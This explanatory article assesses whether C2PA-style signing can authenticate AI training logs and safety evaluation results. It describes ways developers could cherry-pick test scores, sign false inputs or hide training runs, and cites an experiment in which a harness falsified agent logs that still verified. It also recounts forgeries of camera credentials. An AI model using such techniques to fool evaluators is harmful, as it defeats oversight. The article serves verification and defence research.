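# Can C2PA-style signing authenticate AI training logs and safety evaluation results?

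## How C2PA signs a photograph, and what changes when a company signs its own records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group, started in 2021, that publishes an open standard for recording where a digital file came from and what has happened to it since. More than 300 organisations, institutions and individuals take part (C2PA, 2025), including Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The standard, usually also called C2PA, defines a signed record that travels with an image, video, sound file or document. Some cameras and phones now write these records when they take a picture, and some editing programs and AI image and video generators also write them.

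When a company trains an AI model, its computers log the data, the code, the computing time and the saved copies of the model. The company also records the model's scores on tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Regulators, auditors, customers and rival companies have reasons to rely on these records, but mostly they have to take the company's word for them. C2PA already specifies how to sign records about files, so one natural proposal is to sign training logs and evaluation results in the same way. Whether that would authenticate them depends on what the signature on a photograph establishes and on who holds the key.

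The developer is the organisation that trains or evaluates the model and makes claims about it, and the verifier is whoever checks those claims. The signer is whoever holds the private key that signs a record. Most of the difficulty arises when the developer is also the signer.

### From the shutter to the reader's screen

Suppose a photojournalist takes a picture with a camera that supports C2PA. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, uses nearly the same example, and version 2.3 (December 2025) describes the steps in detail.

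The camera computes a hash of the image file, which is a short number that a public formula derives from the file's bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. Brightening a single pixel of a 20-megabyte photograph completely changes its 32-byte hash under the common SHA-256 formula.

The camera also writes a set of assertions. An assertion is one statement about the file, such as the model of the camera or the fact that the file is new, not an edited copy. C2PA lists 20 standard assertions in its white paper, and companies may define more, but only two are compulsory. One gives the actions performed on the file ("created", "edited", "published"). The other is the hard binding, which contains the file's hash and so ties the record to those exact bytes. If someone copies the record onto another photograph, the hash no longer matches. The record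 normally sits inside the JPEG file it describes, so adding it changes the file. The camera therefore leaves the record's own bytes out of the hash and notes which bytes it left out.

The claim comes next. It lists the hashes of all the assertions, with "created" and "gathered" assertions in separate lists. Created assertions are the signer's own statements. Gathered assertions came from somewhere else, such as a caption the photographer typed in, and the signer does not vouch for them. A GPS position in the photograph's ordinary metadata becomes the signer's statement only when the camera copies it into a created assertion, even if the hard binding already covers those bytes.

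The camera then signs the claim. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret private key can compute from a message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A bank can sign a statement in this way, for example, and its customers can confirm that the bank issued it without gaining the power to issue one themselves. If H is the hash function, a₁ to aₙ are the assertions, and sk and pk are the private and public keys, the scheme is roughly this:

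claim c = (H(a₁), H(a₂), …, H(aₙ))

signature s = Sign(sk, c)

A checker accepts the record if Verify(pk, c, s) succeeds, every assertion hashes to its entry in c, and the hash in the hard binding matches the file. One signature therefore protects the claim, the assertions and the picture. If a pixel changes, the file no longer matches the hard binding. If an assertion changes, it no longer matches its entry in the claim, and if the claim changes, the signature fails to verify. The assertions, the claim and the signature together make up the manifest, which for this photograph would hold the camera's model, a thumbnail, the hash of the picture and the signature over all of them.

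A public key is a long number that doesn't identify its holder. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a named holder. For example, a browser uses a certificate to confirm that it has reached a bank's real website. C2PA uses the same kind of certificate. Since version 2.0, its default list of accepted authorities has covered certificates for hardware and software, so the signer named in our photograph's certificate is a camera product, not the photographer.

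If the camera is online, it also gets a time-stamp by sending a hash of the signature to an independent time-stamping authority, which signs the hash together with the current time. This establishes that the signature existed by that time, but the photograph may have been taken much earlier. A manifest without a time-stamp stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires. Some manifests contain only a time written in by the signer, which is much weaker evidence. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) examined 187 videos from the BytePlus generation service, and all of them passed its checks of signature, file and model name. However, the manifests it inspected had only the signer's stated time and no trusted time-stamp, so they didn't prove when the videos were signed.

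When the newspaper crops the picture, the original becomes an ingredient, meaning an earlier file used to make the new one. The editing program checks the ingredient's manifest, stores the result and signs a new manifest for the cropped file. The editor may remove some assertions from the old manifest, such as the location to protect a source, but the new claim must list what was removed. The rules forbid removing the list of actions or the hard binding.

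Finally, a reader opens the picture in a validator, C2PA's term for software that can check it. The validator recomputes the hashes, checks the signature, and follows the certificates up to an authority on the C2PA Trust List. Under the specification, a manifest can be well-formed, valid or trusted, and each grade includes the one before.

### What "trusted" means

The highest grade can be mistaken for a finding that a file's assertions are true. C2PA says its trust model concerns the identity of the signer. The person looking at the file is outside the model and has to use that identity, along with any other signs, to decide whether the assertions are true. C2PA also states in the white paper that credentials establish only whether provenance data is well-formed, free from tampering and tied to a signer on a known list, not whether it is true. Version 2.4 appeared in April 2026, and C2PA's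 *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), which follows that version, still describes a system made up of assertions, a claim and the signer's signature on the claim.

A "trusted" photograph of a flood is a file that has not changed since a camera of a recognised make signed it. It could still be a photograph of a film set. That assurance is often good enough for news pictures, because the camera's maker has no stake in whether the street flooded. The photographer may have a motive to deceive, but should have no access to the maker's signing key, which is stored in the camera.

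Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed C2PA versions 2.2 to 2.4 with formal methods and concluded that the standard fails to achieve its own security goals. The signed data does not refer to the time-stamp, so an attacker can replace the time-stamp without triggering a warning from the validator. The researchers also changed the GPS position in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which was possible because the position was stored in bytes that the hash excludes, and a conforming validator displayed the false location. Validators sometimes give conflicting results for the same file, and they are not required to check whether a certificate has been revoked. An unchanged image file from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later.

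These findings matter for any record that people will want to consult years later, such as training logs. Most of the flaws can be repaired. Golaszewski and colleagues propose repairs, and version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, though by their account version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. The time-stamp attack also wouldn't normally help a dishonest developer who wants to pretend that a test came before a product's release. That developer needs the record to look older, but an honest authority stamps only the present moment, so a replacement stamp would normally make it look newer. It seems fair, then, to assume for the sake of argument that C2PA has been repaired, and to ask what it would do for an AI company's records.

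### What the records contain, and six questions to ask of them

A training log records, as training proceeds, how a model is made. It typically identifies the datasets and the order in which the model saw them, the version of the code, and settings such as the learning rate and random seeds. It also gives the model's error at regular steps, the number of chips used and the hours they ran, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved partway through. A training transcript is a record of the data, settings and checkpoints complete enough for someone else to repeat the run.

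An evaluation result is shorter but depends on just as many details. For a result such as "the model refused 98 of 100 requests for help with a cyberattack", these include the checkpoint, the set of requests, how they were put to the model, the number of attempts at each, the model's answers, and the person or program that marked them. A change to any of these may change the number of refusals reported.

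Different readers need different facts from these records. A regulator may need to know whether a training run passed a legal threshold of computing power. An auditor wants to be sure that the safety score came from the model on sale and not from a more cautious version. A hospital that buys the model wants to know how it behaves with patients. A rival company that has agreed to limit its training runs if others do the same wants to know that no larger run is under way elsewhere.

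A company would face no technical obstacle to signing its training logs or evaluation results with C2PA. A manifest can be stored in a separate file from the records it describes, and one kind of hard binding covers a whole collection of files. The specification gives the folders of an AI training set as an example of such a collection. C2PA also has guidance for AI models. The separate issue of what a verifier would learn from the signature can be divided into six questions.

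| Question | What it asks | Of a photograph | Of a safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Did the record change after signing? | Did anyone alter the pixels? | Did anyone edit the score? |
| Origin | Who signed it? | Which make of camera? | The developer, or an outside tester? |
| Time | When did they sign it? | By what date did the signed picture exist? | Did the result exist before the model's release? |
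| Truth | Does the record match what happened? | Was this a street or a film set? | Did this model really give these answers? |
| Completeness | Did anyone leave something out? | Do other frames show a different scene? | Were there other tests with worse scores? |
| Validity | Does the thing measured bear on safety? | Does the picture support the story beside it? | Do 100 refusals predict behaviour in real use? |

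A signature addresses integrity, origin (with a certificate) and time (with a time-stamp). It leaves truth, completeness and validity open, and better cryptography could not change that. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof for the case of truth. A verifier has a correctly signed statement and no other evidence about its content. Suppose there are two worlds in which the keys, the signed bytes and everything else the verifier receives are identical, but the statement is true in one and false in the other. The verifier's procedure has the same input in both worlds, so it must give the same answer, which is wrong in one of them.

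In the evaluation above, the model might have refused 98 requests in one world and 60 in the other. The file records 98 in both, in the second case because an employee typed that number or because the grading program had a bug. The proof holds even if nobody lies, as long as the signer can be mistaken.

A valid signature also doesn't show that a record is complete. A developer who runs a test twenty times with different settings and signs only the best score produces a signature as valid as that of a developer who ran the test once. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) makes a similar point about media, that checking a signature cannot reveal events nobody recorded. C2PA recommends that a list of actions declare whether it includes all of them, but that declaration is another assertion by the signer. The rule about removed assertions doesn't help either, because it covers statements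 that someone signed and later removed, and an omitted test was never in the record.

A test can lack validity even when everything else is in order, because a developer may sign an accurate and complete record of a test that has little to do with the danger in question. Establishing validity requires knowledge of how models behave outside the test, which a record of the test doesn't contain.

The proof assumes that the verifier's only evidence about the content is the signed statement. It does not apply to a verifier who can also repeat part of the work, inspect the machines, or compare the record with someone else's.

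### Altering an honest record, and signing a false one

C2PA's implementation guidance gives an example of an attack. Alice, a citizen journalist, films civil unrest and signs the video, and a copy of her manifest goes to a repository that a group of news organisations maintains. Years later, Mallory replaces her manifest with his own and presents the video as recent. Bob, a news producer, is suspicious and computes a fingerprint based on how the video looks, which still matches after small changes to the file. He uses it to search the repository, finds Alice's manifest with an earlier time-stamp, and rejects Mallory's version.

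The system works here because Mallory is an outsider. He cannot sign as Alice, so he has to sign as himself, and he cannot tamper with the copy in the repository. If he had edited her video and left her manifest in place, the hard binding would have failed. Anything he does leaves a mismatch with something Alice made earlier.

Now suppose that Alice staged the unrest. Her signature is genuine, her time-stamp is the earliest, and the copy in the repository matches the file byte for byte. Bob's search would confirm her story, because there is no honest original that differs from the false record.

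A developer who signs its own training logs is in Alice's position, not Mallory's. Its staff write the logging software, decide when logging starts and stops, and hold the key. The certificate names the company correctly. A validator would grade the manifest "trusted", but the verifier would still have to decide whether to believe the company, which is the question the verifier set out to answer. Signing many records in sequence does not change this. *Witnessd* (2026) observes that an author with a signed series of drafts could have made up and signed them all afterwards. A developer could likewise invent a plausible curve of falling error for a training run that never took place and sign it day by day.

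Experimental evidence from a related kind of record, the logs of AI agents, supports this. When an AI model works as an agent, a program called a harness passes its messages to the tools it uses and records what happens. Many safety evaluations produce their records this way. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to one harness, aider. Each entry in the chain includes the hash of the previous entry, so any later change breaks the chain. They then made the harness falsify its log as it ran, omitting a reply from the model in 14 runs and inserting a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain verified in all 28. They also audited sixteen agent frameworks in current use and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

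Records can also be incomplete without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, the records from 19 lacked calls that the model had made, yet all of those records looked complete.

An attentive reader can easily miss an alteration in a record. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and gave the altered and clean copies to three AI models and to human annotators. The model that best distinguished them flagged 49 per cent of the altered copies and 5 per cent of the clean ones. The human panel flagged 37 per cent and 10 per cent. Checking against a second record worked better. The researchers kept a ledger outside the harness, at the points where the harness called the model and acted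 on its surroundings, and compared the two records. On runs for which they had fixed every rule in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

This is strong evidence that having a second party keep records matters more than sealing the first party's records more securely, but the test conditions were easier than those of a large training run. The runs lasted at most seven minutes, and the researchers controlled the sandbox the harness ran in. A training run can occupy thousands of chips for months in buildings that the developer owns or rents, and it is not obvious where an outsider could keep a separate log.

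One candidate is the hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a computer designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside. A hospital, for example, could run a program in a TEE on a rented server to analyse patient records without showing them to the server's owner. Remote attestation is a report of which software a TEE has loaded, signed with a key in the chip. Before sending the records, the hospital can request this report and compare the hash of the loaded program with that of the program it approved. This is attractive for a safety test because the developer does not hold the chip's key. But the report identifies the software, and if the developer loads a milder model than the one it sells, the software may still score that model accurately.

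Another candidate is a transparency log, a public append-only list in which anyone can detect whether an entry was later deleted or altered. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) describes a directory of AI agents that uses the log of Sigstore, a software-signing service, and lets users demand proof that a signed record is in the log. C2PA does not require such a log. A developer can enter the hash of a test result without publishing the result itself. The hash serves as a commitment, which fixes the content of the file without revealing it. Runs that the developer never enters will not appear in the log.

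Commitments make it somewhat harder for a dishonest developer to falsify its logs. A developer that keeps its logs private can rewrite them after an accident, when it knows what investigators are looking for. A developer that publishes a commitment to its logs every week has to invent any false entries in the week they describe, before it knows which weeks a verifier will ask to see, and then keep all later entries consistent with them. If other evidence exposes a false entry, the signature makes it hard for the developer to deny having written it.

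## C2PA's own guidance for datasets, models and checkpoints

The idea of signing AI records the way cameras sign photographs is about as old as C2PA. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposed a system called VAMP to protect the components engineers use to build a model. The three researchers, who worked at Microsoft, adapted VAMP from AMP, the technology behind an alliance of Microsoft, the BBC, CBC and the New York Times to authenticate news pictures and video.

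VAMP is a defence against poisoning. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the training data so that the model learns something harmful. For example, a face-recognition model trained on altered photographs might let the attacker log in as someone else. In software poisoning, the attacker alters the training program or a library it uses. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the weights of the finished model.

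Under VAMP, a dataset's creator hashes it and signs a manifest for it, and software suppliers do the same for their code. The developer recomputes the hashes before training and starts only if they match. The developer then signs a manifest for the model that points to the manifests of everything that went into it, and customers check the model before they use it. Stokes and colleagues kept all the fields of the media format and renamed only one, from MediaID to ObjectID.

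Batches were harder to verify. A model learns from its data in small batches, and a developer may want to check each batch as the program loads it. The boundaries depend on the batch size, which developers usually choose by experiment, so the dataset's creator would have to compute hashes for every size someone might choose. VAMP also records each manifest, or its hash, in a public ledger. The ledger preserves the order of publication, which a signature alone cannot do because the signer's clock may be set wrong.

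Stokes and colleagues designed these checks to help a developer catch attackers, including insiders. They did not design them to detect a developer that falsifies its own records.

### What C2PA defines for AI files

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* cites the Microsoft paper and addresses the same attacks, using existing parts of the standard. The guidance is somewhat dated, with examples from about November 2023, when version 1.4 of the standard introduced hashes for collections of files. For AI output other than media, it still recommends a label that version 2.2 replaced in May 2025. Some examples also contain mistakes. Three different files have the same hash, and one entry uses SHA-1, an old hash function for which researchers have constructed two different files with the same hash. C2PA's newer work on AI, which follows version 2.4, mainly concerns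 labels for AI-generated media.

The main example in the guidance is a model that outlines brain tumours in medical scans. An asset type assertion identifies it as a model in OpenVINO, a format from Intel. C2PA lists three ingredients of the model, each with a web address and a hash: a file that describes the structure of the network, a file that contains its parameters, and a zip file of the training data. Dataset files usually can't contain a manifest, so it goes in a separate file, called a sidecar, and an asset reference assertion gives the address of the data.

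For a dataset or model with many files, C2PA provides the collection data hash, a list of file names with a hash for each. The list need not include every file in a folder, and C2PA warns that an adversary can therefore add files without invalidating the binding. If a manifest lists 4,000 files and an attacker adds one more to the folder, all 4,000 hashes still match. A training program that loads every file in the folder will read the attacker's file, so it should load only the files on the list.

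Size is another problem. C2PA mentions training sets with trillions of items, and a trillion SHA-256 hashes would take up 32 terabytes. Developers would have to pack many items into each file and hash the packed files.

Datasets and earlier models can both be ingredients. When a developer fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further on new data, the new model's manifest names the base model and the new dataset. C2PA allows a developer to record a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that changes how a base model behaves and cannot run on its own, either as a fine-tuned model or as one of two models that work together. Two honest developers could therefore record the same arrangement quite differently, and a verifier's software would have to recognise both versions.

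C2PA recommends treating each checkpoint as a separate model, with the previous checkpoint and the training dataset as its ingredients. This is meant to show which released version descends from which. C2PA also accepts a manifest for the final model alone if there are no intermediate checkpoints or the developer will not base a release on them. A verifier who wants a record of the whole run would have to require the checkpoint manifests separately.

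### A manifest chain for a small training run

Suppose a small company trains a model on 4,000 text files. Training takes 30 hours on 8 accelerators (specialised chips), or 240 accelerator hours. The company saves a checkpoint every 10 hours. It then sends the last checkpoint 100 requests for help with a cyberattack. The model refuses 98 of them, and an employee writes a report.

Six manifests would cover this. Below, square brackets stand for a signed manifest with the listed contents, d₁ to d₄₀₀₀ are the data files, W₁ to W₃ are the weights of the three checkpoints, and x₁ to x₄ are the company's other statements:

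M(data) = [H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(d₄₀₀₀)]

M(code) = [H(code)]

M₁ = [H(W₁), H(M(data)), H(M(code)), x₁]

M₂ = [H(W₂), H(M₁), H(M(data)), H(M(code)), x₂]

M₃ = [H(W₃), H(M₂), H(M(data)), H(M(code)), x₃]

M(test) = [H(report), H(M₃), H(prompts), x₄]

The company signs and time-stamps M(data) and M(code) before training starts. The manifest for checkpoint 1 begins with a "created" action and names the data and the code as ingredients. C2PA's older guidance labels training data as a component of the model, as if someone had pasted it in. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) gives a better label, "inputTo", which means a computation used the ingredient. The manifest for checkpoint 2 begins with an "opened" action and names checkpoint 1 as its parent, just as the manifest of a cropped photograph names the original. The manifest for checkpoint 3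 follows the same pattern, and the evaluation report's manifest names checkpoint 3 as the model the company tested.

C2PA has no standard place for some of the other statements. A developer may add custom assertions under a label that begins with its own internet domain name, written backwards. Here the company might write these two, the first in M₃ and the second in M(test):

```
com.example.training
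  steps: 2001 to 3000
  accelerator_hours: 80

com.example.evaluation
  test: cyberattack requests, version 1.2
  attempts_per_request: 1
  refused: 98 of 100
```

The table sorts the contents of the chain by how much of each the standard already defines.

| Item | Where it would go | Does C2PA define it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a checkpoint | Hard binding | Yes |
| Type of model or dataset | Asset type assertion | Yes |
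| Data files | Collection data hash, ingredient | Yes |
| Previous checkpoint | Ingredient | Yes |
| Training code | Ingredient | Yes, as a file |
| Date of signing | Time-stamp | Yes |
| Test prompts | Ingredient of type "prompt" | Yes, but for generated media |
| Sampling settings | Ingredient of type "parameters" | Yes, but with free-form contents |
| Learning rate, order of batches | Custom assertion | No |
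| Accelerator hours | Custom assertion | No |
| Name and version of the test | Custom assertion | No |
| Score, attempts, method of marking | Custom assertion | No |

The entries for prompts and sampling settings come from C2PA's method for recording how someone made an AI image. C2PA's example is a file with a random seed, the number of steps and two other settings. A developer could use the same entry types to record a safety test, including the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary between attempts.

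Version 2.4 also added an assertion called "ai-disclosure", but none of its named fields is for computing time, a test version or a score. Google (2026) lists the fields in published code: the model's type, name and identifier, the degree of human oversight, the scientific domain of the content, and a space for extra metadata.

A general validator can confirm that nobody has changed a custom assertion, but it cannot interpret its contents. It would accept a figure of 8, 80 or 800 accelerator hours. Companies may also count hours differently, for example by including or excluding those lost when a job crashed. A regulator would need them to agree on a definition before adding up their computing use.

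Even so, the chain would be useful to a hospital that has downloaded checkpoint 3. The hospital can hash its copy of the weights, find the same hash in M₃, and see that M(test) points to M₃. The hospital then knows that the company attributes the 98 refusals to these exact weights, not to a version that refuses more often. A customer who only uses the model over the internet cannot make this check, because they never receive the weights.

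The chain also makes later changes harder. If the company replaces checkpoint 1 after the run, it has to re-sign every later manifest, and the new time-stamps will be dated after the run ended.

However, no hash in the chain shows that W₂ came from training W₁ on the declared data. The company could sign 4,000 files and train on 5,000, and every check would succeed. It could also train twice from checkpoint 2 with different settings, test both results, and sign only the better one as checkpoint 3. Each manifest names what came before it, so a verifier who starts from checkpoint 3 would not learn of the other branch or of any private test runs. A working system such as Atlas, a research project that implements such manifests, would have the same gaps unless it had other evidence about the run.

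### Evidence from the hardware

One such source is remote attestation. C2PA defines an assertion to hold it in an extension written for version 1.3 of the standard, and mentions AI models that run in protected hardware as one use. The program that writes the manifest assembles the claim without the attestation and hashes it. A key in the hardware then signs that hash together with a measurement of the program that requested the signature. The program adds the result to the manifest as another assertion, and the developer signs the whole manifest.

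The developer signs after the attestation is signed, so that the developer's signature covers the attestation. If an attacker removes the attestation, the developer's signature breaks. The attestation can also contain the developer's public key, which will not match if an attacker substitutes another signature. C2PA notes that the design does not prevent someone from removing or replacing the attestation and the developer's signature together.

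If the company in the example added an attestation to M₃, the verifier would have evidence that a particular training program had requested it. The company could not produce that evidence with its own signing key. How much this helps depends on where the program got its facts, since C2PA warns that "user-input is hearsay as far as the attesting application is concerned". The attestation makes the figure of 80 accelerator hours more credible if the program measured it, but if the program copied the figure from a settings file that an employee had typed, the attestation shows only that the program copied it.

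The specification is also unfinished. C2PA asks implementers for comments on it and describes the steps for an attestation-aware validator as preliminary. C2PA wrote those steps for claims with a single list of assertions. Since version 2.0, claims have had separate lists for created and gathered assertions, so engineers have to adapt the published steps before using them.

### Can signed partitions rule out cherry-picking?

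Developers usually divide a dataset into partitions, train the model on one and measure its performance on the others. C2PA recommends a credential for each partition, and suggests that statistical analysis of the training, test and evaluation partitions can then "prove that those data sets were not cherry picked" and show that they are representative of each other and the real world. This is the closest the guidance comes to addressing completeness, but it overstates what the analysis can prove.

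A statistician first needs the data, which the hashes do not reveal. The developer would have to hand over the partitions or let the verifier run an analysis on them. The signature would then show that these were the files the developer had declared.

Even with access to the partitions, a verifier can miss selection that happened before the split. Suppose the company has 10,000 test questions, deletes the 1,000 that its model handles worst, and divides the other 9,000 at random. The partitions will closely resemble each other, so comparing them will not reveal the deletion. To detect it, the verifier needs a record of the original 10,000.

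The company may also select questions during the split. Suppose the model answers 80 per cent of the 9,000 questions correctly and the company publishes its score on a random sample of 100. The standard deviation of that score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. If the company instead draws a thousand samples and publishes the highest score, that score will typically be about 92 per cent. With only 100 questions, the chosen sample would probably still look ordinary in its topics and wording.

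A procedure with four steps would prevent this second trick:

1. The company publishes a commitment to the whole pool of questions, with a time-stamp, and states how it will choose the sample.
2. After that date, it takes a random number r from a source that it cannot control, such as a public lottery.
3. It computes H(r, j) for each question number j and uses the 100 questions with the smallest results.
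4. The verifier repeats the calculation and checks that the company used those questions.

C2PA could supply the hash and the time-stamp for the first step, and the sampling rule could go in a custom assertion. The company must fix the pool before it knows r, because otherwise it could rearrange the questions until the draw suited it.

The company could still delete the hard questions before it commits to the pool, so someone else would have to supply the pool or review how the company assembled it. To check whether the questions represent the real world, a hospital would have to compare them with a separate sample of what its own patients ask. Even that wouldn't prove they are representative, because a test on a small sample can easily miss a difference that matters.

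### Why engineers often use other formats

Before AI companies faced a similar problem, software engineers needed to know which parts had gone into a program and whether anyone had altered them. Several formats for this now cover AI models too.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes the simplest of these, a specification for signing models. The developer hashes every file in the model, signs the list of hashes, and distributes the signature in a separate file. The developer can sign with Sigstore, which also records the signing in a transparency log. This serves roughly the same purpose as C2PA's collection data hash but is much simpler.

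The in-toto format describes steps as well as files. A project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps and the keys that may sign each one. Whoever carries out a step signs the hashes of its input and output files, and a checker compares these records with the layout. This suits a training run rather well, because a layout could require an outside tester's key for the evaluation, so that a report signed by the developer would fail the check. C2PA has no equivalent list of required steps. In-toto also has a standard record for test results, with fields for the configuration and for the tests that passed or failed.

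SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for a bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software. SPDX 3.0 added fields for a model's hyperparameters, performance and training energy use, and CycloneDX can include a model card with performance measurements. These formats already define some of what C2PA leaves to custom assertions. SPDX 2.3 files carry no signature, so an attacker can change the hashes inside them, and C2PA proposes signing them with C2PA. Signing them is sensible, but engineers can also do it with ordinary signing tools.

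The strongest reason to choose C2PA is that its records can link a photograph to a model and the model to its output. A picture in a training set may already have a manifest from a camera. The dataset's manifest can list the picture as an ingredient, the model's manifest can list the dataset, and the manifest of an image that the model generates can list the model. Someone who opens the generated image could in principle follow these links back to the original picture. The distinction between created and gathered assertions is also useful because it lets a developer include an outside tester's comments without vouching for them.

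These advantages matter little to an engineer who handles no media, and the format is inconvenient. A C2PA manifest is a binary structure inside a container from the JPEG family of image standards. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* describes a text version for export and reporting, but it may omit some of the original and is not intended as an input format. OpenSSF signatures and in-toto records are written in JSON, a common text format, and their tools fit into the systems engineers already use to build and release software. A company can also combine the formats, since a C2PA manifest can name an SPDX file or an in-toto record as an ingredient and include its hash.

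## Forged camera credentials: what happens when the device's owner is the adversary

A C2PA camera signs pictures on its manufacturer's behalf, with a key that the photographer never sees. But the photographer keeps the camera at home, chooses its settings and decides what goes on the memory card. An AI developer would be in almost the same position if a regulator required its computers to contain a signing key that the developer could not read. Camera and phone makers have already tried this arrangement, and in two cases since August 2025, owners have made a genuine device sign a false record.

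### The Nikon Z6 III

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware 2.00 for the Z6 III, making the camera its first with C2PA credentials. Nikon (2025) presented the credentials as a way for news organisations and other professionals to prove that a photo came from a Nikon camera. Owners applied for a certificate through Nikon's online service and loaded it onto the camera. According to a footnote in the announcement, pictures edited in the camera would get no provenance record.

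About a week later Adam Horshack, a photographer with two Z6 IIIs, found a security flaw in the camera's signing. The camera can blend a picture already on its memory card with a new exposure. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, published on 4 September, it did this with a picture from Horshack's other Z6 III, which had no certificate, and signed the result. The signed picture showed the words "Hacked by Horshack!" and passed a check by a public online tool.

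Nikon suspended the service the next day, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* reported. Horshack then got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signed file was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen. Later in September, Nikon told users by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch.

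Neither step stopped the forgeries. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* explains that the suspension only prevented Nikon from issuing new certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's service, which would remove the certificate, so a forger only had to stay offline. Revocation had little effect because the available checking tools did not look for it by default. When Horshack turned that check on, his forged pictures correctly failed.

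At least one validator was still accepting forged files in 2026. Golaszewski and colleagues gave two conforming validators an AI image signed by Horshack's camera. Adobe's validator reported the signature as valid, the other reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025, so it may have taken effect some weeks after Nikon's email.

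Nikon promised to announce when the service would resume, but it was still disabled almost a year later, on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Firmware 2.01 followed in October, but the changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) include nothing about signing.

Nikon's design assumed that any picture data reaching the signing step had come from that camera's own sensor. The blending function made this assumption false, and Horshack exploited that without breaking the camera's cryptography. When PetaPixel first reported the flaw, it suggested that the camera could either refuse to blend unsigned pictures or leave blended pictures unsigned. Both remedies are simple in principle, so Nikon's engineers had probably not checked where each of the camera's functions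 got its data.

### Phones with the highest security rating

C2PA runs a conformance programme for products that create or check credentials. A product that creates them receives an assurance level, which the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes as the level of confidence that the claims the product signs "reflect its intended behavior". There are two levels so far, and Level 2 is stricter. Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google's camera app had reached Level 2 on the Pixel 10 phone.

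The phone creates each signing key inside a security chip that strongly resists key extraction. Before Google issues a certificate for the key, the phone must send a remote attestation. Google uses it to check that the phone is genuine, that it booted an approved version of Android, and that the request came from a registered app. The attestation also shows Google how recent the phone's security updates are. Each key signs only one picture, so nobody can use the keys to link two pictures to the same phone.

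Early in 2026, this design looked fairly strong. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026) described secure signing as especially hard on personal computers, because the owner can modify any program on the machine. It called the problem "relatively tractable" on phones, which can report whether their owner has taken that kind of control.

*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 25 August 2026) includes an AI-generated picture with valid credentials that describe it as an unedited photograph from the Pixel camera app. The signing key never left the phone's security chip. If an owner takes full control of an Android phone by the official route, this changes start-up settings that the attestation covers, and Google refuses to issue a certificate. Taking control through a security flaw leaves those settings unchanged, so the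 attestation that the phone started up with approved software is still accurate. The owner can then have the chip sign any file in the camera app's name.

Buchanan first did this with a cheap hardware attack that Google cannot realistically prevent on phones it has already sold. By the time of publication, anyone could download software that gave the same control over fully updated Pixels. Buchanan reports testing that software on the Pixel 8a and 9a, but Google announced the rating for the Pixel 10. The same reasoning applies to the Pixel 10 if someone finds a suitable flaw in it. In October, contestants at a hacking competition won $560,000 for attacks on the Pixel 10 (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*), though some of those attacks may not have given full control.

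Lynch and Hanna had acknowledged that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and that both must be kept up to date. The failed assumption was that a phone that started up with approved, updated software would still be under that software's control when it signed.

Buchanan had reported the weaknesses to the companies concerned at least 90 days earlier. Neither Google nor C2PA appears to have published a response. On the day of publication, the label "Captured with a camera" disappeared from a forged video Buchanan had put on YouTube, presumably because someone at Google removed the label by hand. A week later, Google extended C2PA credentials to its Messages app (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*).

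### A protected key can sign a false input

Suppose a regulator has a security chip fitted to the server of the small company that signed its checkpoints, and only this chip can sign. The training program counts the accelerator hours since the last checkpoint and writes the number to memory. A second program reads the number and puts it in the manifest, which the chip signs. If the true figure is 800 and an engineer changes it to 80 before the second program reads it, the chip will sign the false figure, even though nobody has stolen the key.

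Training also has a close equivalent of Nikon's blending function. Engineers routinely load a saved checkpoint to continue a run after a crash. If the company's software signs every checkpoint it saves without checking where the loaded one came from, the company could load weights from a large undeclared run, train them for a few more minutes, and receive a signed checkpoint whose history shows only those minutes. PetaPixel's remedy would work here too. The software could refuse to load an unsigned checkpoint, or it could list the checkpoint as an ingredient without credentials so that a verifier would know to ask about it.

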